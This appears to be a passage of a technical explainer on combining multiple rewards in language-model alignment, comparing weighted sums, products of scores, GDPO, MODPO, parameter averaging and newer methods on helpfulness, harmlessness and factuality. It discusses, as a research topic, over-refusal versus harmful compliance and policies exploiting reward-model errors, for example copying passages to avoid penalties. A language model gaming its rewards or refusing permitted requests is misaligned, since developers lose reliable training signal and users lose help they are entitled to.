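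Workers compared answers from Fine-Grained RLHF and ordinary RLHF on 200 test questions. They rated the Fine-Grained answer better overall on 61 questions (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), and called the other 90 (45%) ties. Two equally good methods would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. Still, Fine-Grained RLHF at least matched ordinary RLHF, which had trained on this same kind of overall comparison. The difference in completeness was clearer, with the Fine-Grained answer rated better in 19.5% of cases and worse in 9.5%. Ordinary RLHF also wrote more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than the starting model, and Fine-Grained RLHF did not. The extra reward models added about 1% to training time, and both kinds of annotation took workers about six minutes per question.

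The earlier finding that single attributes are easier to predict than overall quality may not explain these gains. Using the same dataset and three attributes, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than highly accurate ones.

### Why relevance and completeness compete

The rewards add up along the answer, so the weights determine which sentences raise the total. At the standard weights, a true sentence with two irrelevant parts gains 0.5 for factuality and loses 0.6 for relevance, a net loss of 0.1 before any effect on completeness or the KL penalty. With a relevance weight of 0.2, the same sentence has a net gain of 0.1. Wu and colleagues trained models at three relevance weights and left the other two weights unchanged.

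| Relevance weight | Net reward for the example sentence | Parts scored relevant | Sentences scored factual | Completeness score | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | +0.1 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

Relevance works like precision, the share of an answer that belongs in it, and completeness works like recall, the share of the needed information that the answer includes. Adding background from the passages tends to raise recall and lower precision. This background also tends to be accurate, because the model can copy it. More than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked were in direct answers to the question, which helps explain why the shortest answers were also the least factual.

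Removing one reward model at a time showed that the three counterbalance each other. Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Its answers became three quarters longer, and the share of relevant parts fell from 51.6% to 24.9%. Without the factuality model, its answers were direct but contained made-up claims, and the share of factual sentences fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. Removing the completeness model did less harm, though the answers became shorter and left out relevant information.

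Some of this competition may come from errors in the relevance model. The team inspected 20 cases in which the model's predictions differed from the workers' judgments, and all 20 involved background or closely related information. A model that could distinguish useful background from padding would penalize complete answers less.

### Denser rewards

The question-answering comparison changed the number of reward models and the timing of rewards together, so it can't show which of the two helped. A second experiment isolates the timing. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue web text without toxic language, using the toxicity score of Perspective, an automatic classifier, as the only source of reward. One version received 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text at the end. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused:

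$$R_j = \text{tox}(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - \text{tox}(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

The sentence-level rewards add up to a constant minus the toxicity of the whole text, because the intermediate terms cancel. They therefore favor the same texts as a single reward for the whole text, but they also identify which sentence is toxic.

The sentence-level version reached a toxicity of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the version with one reward for the whole text and 0.192 for the original model. Each figure is the toxicity of the most toxic of four continuations per prompt, averaged over prompts. The sentence-level version also learned faster and kept its text more fluent. This is good evidence for denser rewards, but it doesn't show whether separate objectives help, because the experiment had only one attribute.

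### What a weighted sum can't select

Fine-Grained RLHF combines its scores with a weighted sum, the most common rule in this field. In the locked-phone example, a weighted sum can't select the limited answer (C), and neither could Safe RLHF's penalty. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, the refusal (A) scores $1-w$, the full procedure (B) scores $w$, and C scores 0.4 for any $w$. Either A or B always scores at least 0.5, so C never scores highest. C would come first at equal weights only if its two scores averaged more than 0.5.

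The KL penalty softens this result, because the trained policy keeps some probability on every answer the starting model might give. At even weights and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, ideal training would multiply the ratio of C's probability to A's by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) states the general rule that a weighted sum misses solutions where the Pareto front curves inward. *Panacea* (2024) proves that for language models, under assumptions the paper describes as practical, weighted sums can recover the entire front. The two results are compatible because the proof concerns average scores over a policy's answers, and mixing two policies fills in any inward curve in those averages. A weighted sum is therefore enough for a developer who cares about average scores, but not for one who wants each user to get an acceptable answer.

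### Normalizing before adding

A second problem appears when developers combine a sum of rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer $j$, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

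With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them first and then apply this formula. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation can then erase the difference between passing one test and passing two. Suppose there are two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same.

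GDPO, developed at Nvidia, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. The first case still gives −0.71 and 0.71, because a reward that both answers fail contributes nothing, but the second now gives −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. The earlier *MO-GRPO* (2025) reweighted rewards by their variance, after finding that GRPO could raise one objective while lowering the others.

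GDPO does not resolve conflicts between rewards. In one of the paper's examples, three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO provides no training signal. At equal weights, GDPO provides none either, because the two rewards are exact opposites and their normalized values cancel, although the paper presents this as a case where GDPO does better. A and B in the phone example are opposites in the same way. In a group of A, B and C, GDPO gives A and B an advantage of 0.13 each and C −0.26 before the final rescaling, so training still favors A and B over C.

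The paper's tests covered tool calling, mathematics and coding, but not harmlessness. The rewards included correctness, format and length. On tool calling, a small Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. Its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later compared GRPO and GDPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. With a Llama model, their average scores were nearly tied, at 5.756 for GRPO and 5.760 for GDPO. With a Qwen model, GRPO scored 5.425 and GDPO 5.600. The paper's own method, which discards answers whose advantages have opposite signs on different rewards, scored 5.808 with Llama and 5.703 with Qwen. All these scores come from the reward models used in training. In the phone example, this method would discard the two extreme answers, A and B, and keep C, which is slightly below the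 group average on both attributes. Training would then make C less likely without directly changing the probability of A or B.

Changing the weights may also have little effect when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues halved the weight of the reward for keeping math answers under a length limit, and the share of overlong answers barely changed. They had more success when they granted the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, recommends the same approach after four variants of GDPO failed to beat an older baseline, though one ran out of memory.

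### Multiplying the scores

For pass-or-fail rewards, granting one only when the answer has earned the other is the same as multiplying them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, extend this idea to ordinary reward models. They call an answer good on an attribute if it would beat a reference answer, such as a standard refusal for harmlessness. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a reward into the probability of that. If the judgments on each attribute are independent for a given prompt and answer, the probability of being good on all of them is the product, and the policy maximizes its logarithm:

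$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two attributes, while another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards, measured relative to the reference answers, both sum to 4.39. Multiplying the probabilities instead favors the balanced answer, which scores 0.81 against 0.45 for the other.

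Wang and colleagues tested this rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, counting how often an answer beat the starting model's median on both attributes. The rule did better than the best of nine weighted sums at every distance from the starting model. Part of the gain comes from the logarithm, which flattens very high rewards and so reduces the incentive to exploit errors in a reward model. Close to the starting model, where such exploitation is rare, the gain probably comes from requiring both qualities.

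OpenAI used a simpler product to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward for an answer as

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the content policy gets a safety score of 0, a minor one gets something in between, and an answer that fully complies gets 1. In the phone example, with harmlessness as the safety score, the product selects C.

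| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Even weighted sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: full answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: limited answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Mixing A and B doesn't help here, because training multiplies each answer's scores together before averaging over answers. An even mix of the two earns a reward of 0, even though it beat C on both average scores.

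A high helpfulness score can still make up for a lower safety score when the two are multiplied, so the product doesn't strictly limit harm. An answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.5 scores 0.5, while a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.4 scores only 0.4. Squaring the safety score would reverse that order, because the first answer would then score 0.25 and the second would still score 0.4. Multiplication therefore sets a trade-off between the two goals even without explicit weights.

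In the table, a plain refusal also earns nothing, just like the full procedure. The product alone would therefore give the model no incentive to refuse a request that has no safe and useful answer. To address this, OpenAI includes indirect helpfulness, which rewards an answer for explaining a refusal or offering safe alternatives. The helpfulness score is high if either direct or indirect helpfulness is high. A refusal that sends the phone's owner to the manufacturer's recovery service might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so it would earn 0.5 and beat C. The outcome depends heavily on how highly the helpfulness model scores such refusals.

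### Evidence from GPT-5

Yuan and colleagues compared the new training with refusal training, which teaches a model either to comply fully or to decline. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an earlier model with refusal training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior.

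| Comparison | Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability. But it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, because the new safety training also includes different example answers, which teach the model to choose between a full answer, a limited one and a refusal with alternatives. A weighted sum with the same examples and the same credit for good refusals might have done about as well.

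In the controlled experiment, OpenAI's automatic graders measured the largest helpfulness gain on malicious prompts, at more than one point on a four-point scale. They also measured a small drop in safety on malicious requests about illicit behavior. On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal gets the lowest grade and safety advice or concrete alternatives get a higher one, so the scale favors much the same behavior as the training reward. The reviewers' verdicts are more independent of that reward.

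When the newer models gave unsafe answers, those answers were usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. This result is consistent with a reward that falls gradually with the severity of a violation, though the other differences between the models may have contributed.

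An outside test had a less favourable result for GPT-5. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and GPT-4o to 52. Landymore, in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, describes the result as strongest on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The group blamed safe-completion training, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). However, OpenAI's comparison used a different older model, o3, and a gap of 11 answers in 120 could be chance. Both comparisons were also between finished products, so neither is grounds for crediting or blaming the training method.

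## Multi-Objective DPO and the choice among trade-offs

Safe RLHF, Fine-Grained RLHF and OpenAI's product of scores each produce one model with one balance between the goals. But a developer may not know the right balance in advance, and different users may want different ones. The developer can instead train several models with different balances and choose among them afterwards. Multi-objective RLHF in the narrow sense (MORLHF) does this by running reinforcement learning separately for each set of weights, on a weighted sum of the rewards, so the amount of training grows with the number of choices. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Multi-Objective DPO (MODPO), which is meant to produce the same set of models without reinforcement learning.

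### From a weighted sum to preference pairs

With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, MORLHF maximizes the average of $\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$ less the KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its weighted score. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. But $Z(x)$ sums over every answer the model could write, and there are far too many to compute.

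Preference pairs offer a way around this. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the equation for one answer from the equation for another. Suppose the pairs record which answer is more helpful. Let $\Delta$ stand for the winner's value minus the loser's, and let $h$ and $s$ mark helpfulness and harmlessness. The subtraction then gives the difference in helpfulness:

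$$\Delta r_h = \frac{\beta}{w_h}\, \Delta \log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - \frac{w_s}{w_h}\, \Delta r_s$$

By the Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma(\Delta r_h)$ is the probability that annotators prefer the winner. MODPO therefore trains the policy $\pi$ to make the observed choices likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_h}\, \Delta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - \frac{w_s}{w_h}\, \Delta r_s\Big)\right]$$

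The second term inside the brackets is the margin. If the more helpful answer is also the more harmless one, the margin is positive and the policy must favor that answer more strongly to fit the data. If the more helpful answer is more harmful, the margin is negative and a weaker preference is enough. With all the weight on helpfulness, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

MODPO still needs a reward model for every objective except the one that supplies the preference pairs. Developers can train these models once and reuse them for every weighting of the objectives, and the loss takes only two more lines of code than DPO's. If no objective comes with preference pairs, developers can use random labels, which favor neither answer, so the training signal comes from the reward models.

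### The locked-phone example

Suppose the starting model gives the refusal (A), the full procedure (B) and the limited answer (C) equal probabilities, and $\beta = 0.5$. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the weighted scores of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing by $\beta$ and taking exponentials gives 1.49, 4.95 and 2.23, which add up to 8.67. The first row below comes from the same calculation with equal weights.

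| Helpfulness weight | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.290 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| 0.8 | 0.172 | 0.571 | 0.257 | 0.674 | 0.275 |

The MODPO loss leads to the same odds. In the second row, B is 3.32 times as probable as A, and the logarithm of 3.32 is 1.2. Multiplying by $\beta/w_h = 0.625$ gives 0.75. The margin is $0.25 \times (0-1) = -0.25$, and subtracting it gives 1, which is B's lead over A in helpfulness. DPO on helpfulness alone would make B 7.4 times as probable as A.

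### When the two methods agree

Zhou and colleagues prove that MODPO has the same optimum as MORLHF for the same weights. The proof assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that both methods use the same accurate rewards, and that the model is flexible enough to represent the optimal policy. It also assumes that the data cover the answers the policy might give and that training finds the minimum of the loss.

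Real training meets these conditions only roughly. MODPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and gets no direct feedback on other answers, whereas MORLHF samples new answers and scores them during training. The reward models may be wrong in both methods, but MORLHF has more opportunity to exploit their errors.

The helpfulness weight must also be above zero because the loss divides by it. For a weight of zero, the team used the harmlessness model, which could already write answers because they had trained it as a policy with DPO.

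### MODPO against a sweep of weights

On BeaverTails, Zhou and colleagues trained models from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on 10,000 examples, with helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In one version of the test, the team relabelled the pairs with public reward models so that it could score each policy with the same models. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both strengths of the KL penalty they tried. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness, while MORLHF was slightly better on harmlessness. The team suggests that harmlessness is easy to learn through reinforcement learning because refusing is enough.

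The MODPO experiments also used QA-Feedback, the question-answering data from Fine-Grained RLHF. They gave overall preference a weight of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1 and assigned the rest to relevance, factuality or completeness. MODPO beat MORLHF in all three pairings, with the clearest gains for relevance and factuality. The reward models for those two attributes output only +1 or −1, which may make the gradients in MORLHF noisier. At low weights on overall preference, some MODPO models copied passages to avoid factual errors or missing information, much as Fine-Grained RLHF did without its relevance model.

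The quality results come from automatic judges. In the BeaverTails experiment with the original human labels, GPT-4 judged harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, and MODPO again had the better Pareto front. On QA-Feedback, the reward models used in training also scored the results, so the test measures which method raised those scores more, and people might not prefer the higher-scoring answers. The researchers also tested models every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the results on a front, which makes every method look better.

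The reduction in compute is clearer. Training one model on BeaverTails took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF. On QA-Feedback, it took 9.4 and 34.0 GPU hours, respectively. At those rates, training six models on BeaverTails would take about 24 GPU hours instead of 83. The total still grows with each trade-off a developer wants to offer.

### Averaging parameters instead of rewards

A cheaper approach needs only one training run per objective. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train a separate model on each reward from the same starting point and then average the models' parameters:

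$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Developers can choose the averaging weights $\lambda_i$ after training, and two training runs give a continuous range of models between two objectives. Averaging the models' parameters tends to work because both models start from the same pretrained parameters and stay close to them. Without this, the averaged model could easily be useless. The method relies on the hypothesis that the averaged model's score on each reward is at least the weighted average of the separate models' scores. The team proved that this holds approximately in a simplified setting, and their experiments support it.

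Rewarded Soups compared its method with MORLHF on summarization, using one reward for completeness and another for factuality. It measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, rewarded soups scored 0.367 and MORLHF 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. The results are close, and rewarded soups used much less compute, but the test was fairly easy. In most of the paper's other text experiments, both reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, so the objectives were less likely to conflict.

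Evidence on helpfulness and harmlessness is less favorable to parameter averaging. In their BeaverTails test with relabelled pairs, Zhou and colleagues averaged the parameters of two DPO models, and MODPO consistently did better than the averaged models. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost by using a person's preferred weights directly as averaging weights. Picking the best averaging weights for each prompt raised the weighted score by up to 13.1% on BeaverTails and 24.7% on summaries. A deployed system couldn't gain that much, because these weights were picked using the scores themselves, but the result suggests that one fixed average suits some prompts much better than others.

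### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

MODPO and MORLHF both use a weighted sum, so neither can rank C first in the phone example. The weights also give poor control over the mix of A and B. Without a KL penalty, the model always gives A when the helpfulness weight is below 0.5 and always gives B when it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all mixes of A and B tie. Eleven evenly spaced weights would produce ten models that always give A or always give B, plus one with an arbitrary mix.

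The KL penalty makes the change gradual, as the two rows of the earlier table show. It also lowers the sum of the average scores, which is 1 for mixes of A and B but about 0.94 and 0.95 in those rows. These policies are on the Pareto front only if staying close to the starting model counts as a further objective.

To select from the parts of a front that curve inward, Kong and colleagues use Tchebyshev utility, which looks at the largest weighted shortfall from the best possible scores:

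$$\max_i\ \mu_i\, |r_i - r_i^*|$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the weight on objective $i$, $r_i^*$ is the best score on it, and a lower result is better. In the phone example with equal weights, A and B each have a shortfall of 0.5 and C has a shortfall of 0.3, so this rule selects C as the best single answer. But Kong and colleagues apply the rule to average rewards. An even mix of A and B averages 0.5 on both scores, so its shortfall is 0.25 and it beats C. For C to win, developers would have to apply the rule to each answer before averaging, as with OpenAI's product of scores.

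The case against weighted sums is stronger for trained models than for ideal policies. Training may produce a model that gives only one kind of answer even when a mix would score as well, and averaging fixed models can reach only some of the trade-offs that full training could.

Real compromises can score better than C, which has low scores by construction. One prompt in the experiments by Kong and colleagues asked how to hack a computer network:

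| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Safety score | Even average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational advice | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.545 |
| Refusal with legitimate security resources | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.695 |
| Bare refusal | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.545 |

A weighted sum with equal weights easily selects the middle answer. The limitation therefore matters most for requests where any partial help is both unsafe and not very useful, and less where the model can offer a good alternative.

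### Separate output layers and conflicting gradients

More recent methods try to stop objectives from interfering with each other during training. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) give one model a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. Their method, MAH-DPO, trains each head with DPO on its own preference pairs while all heads share the rest of the network. To generate an answer, the model combines the heads' outputs using weights that a user can change.

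The method was compared with MODPO, averaged DPO models, and PPO on an equally weighted sum of rewards. The data came from UltraFeedback, and reward models scored the answers.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| PPO, equal weights | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| Averaged DPO models | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
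| MAH-DPO, equal weights | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

PPO gained the most helpfulness but pushed honesty and truthfulness below the base model. Shen and colleagues argue from this for keeping the objectives separate rather than optimizing one combined reward. Yet the three scores add up to about 1.11 for PPO and 1.20 for MODPO, so PPO also did worse on the combined reward it was supposed to maximize. The comparison is approximate because the team normalized the rewards before adding them. Still, it suggests that the problem was more with that PPO run than with the weighted sum. The three attributes also tend to rise together in this data, so a large loss on two of them was not inevitable.

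MAH-DPO's lead mostly disappears when the goals conflict. In a test built from 7,500 pairs where helpfulness and honesty conflict, it scored 0.612 on helpfulness and 0.353 on honesty with equal weights, compared with 0.613 and 0.339 for MODPO. The method seems to improve several attributes at once, but it gives users little choice between trade-offs. On mathematics problems, moving all the weight from the accuracy head to the engagement head changed accuracy from 73.5% to 72.7% and engagement from 86.7% to 88.4%.

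*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method that changes the training updates. RACO computes a DPO gradient for each objective and adds the gradients together using the chosen weights. It then corrects the result toward a direction that helps the objective making the least progress. RACO caps each objective's share of this correction at its chosen weight, because uncapped corrections often favored the less important objective too much.

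On Reddit summaries, RACO had the best Pareto front for quality against conciseness, two goals that conflict outright in 60% of the pairs. It also had better fronts than its competitors on BeaverTails. GPT-5.1, instructed to judge harmlessness first, preferred RACO's answers in most comparisons, but some of RACO's win rates were below 50%. The team attributes these lower rates to RACO giving up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness.

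These results don't show that RACO beats MODPO, because they compare RACO only with AMoPO, another method without reward models, and DPO loss weighting, which adds two DPO losses and has no margin. MODPO beat loss weighting when Zhou and colleagues used it as a baseline. The two methods have different optima because loss weighting averages the probabilities of annotators' choices, while MODPO combines the rewards behind those choices. For A and B alone, with a helpfulness weight of 0.8, loss weighting makes B about 3.1 times as probable as A, compared with 3.3 for MODPO. The gap widens when the rewards differ more.

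RACO's convergence theorem also limits what the method can add in principle, because any point where training settles is a critical point of the same weighted loss, where small changes no longer reduce the loss. RACO's advantage must therefore come from reaching a better critical point or from making more progress in the time available.

### Recent comparisons of whole fronts

Two papers from the second half of 2026 compare ways to offer many trade-offs without training a model for each. In August, Kong and colleagues proposed training one model per objective and then mixing the models differently at each layer and for each prompt. An evolutionary search picks the small networks that control the mixing. On BeaverTails, this method matched MORLHF, which trained a separate model for each of 11 weights, and had a much wider Pareto front than rewarded soups. On an assistant task with three objectives,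 MORLHF kept the broadest coverage, though it did poorly where harmlessness had a high weight. The team ran MORLHF only once per weight, so some of these differences may be noise.

In October, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) introduced MAESTRO, which trains a single model to follow weights given in its prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." It uses PPO on many different weights and shifts training toward those on which the model currently performs worst. The table shows helpfulness and harmlessness results on BeaverTails. Hypervolume here is the area of score combinations that a front matches or beats, so higher is better.

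| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MORLHF, 11 models | 101.94 | not reported |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 |

Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded MORLHF's using about as much compute as a single MORLHF run. MAESTRO also stayed ahead when they scored the helpfulness and harmlessness of the same answers with reward models that no method had trained on, so it is less likely to have simply exploited errors in the original reward models. Its advantage was negligible on summaries, where the two rewards were nearly independent and there was little to trade off.

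The ranking of the other methods is less certain because the team had to rebuild some of them. Their version of MO-ODPO, which also puts the weights in the prompt but trains with DPO, produced almost no range of trade-offs. The original was reported to produce a wide range, with a larger model and longer training.

Neither comparison included MODPO. If its savings in GPU time were the same in Lee and colleagues' setup, training 11 MODPO models would take about 30 GPU hours, still more than three times as many as MAESTRO. But MODPO could take fewer GPU hours for a developer who needs only one or two trade-offs.
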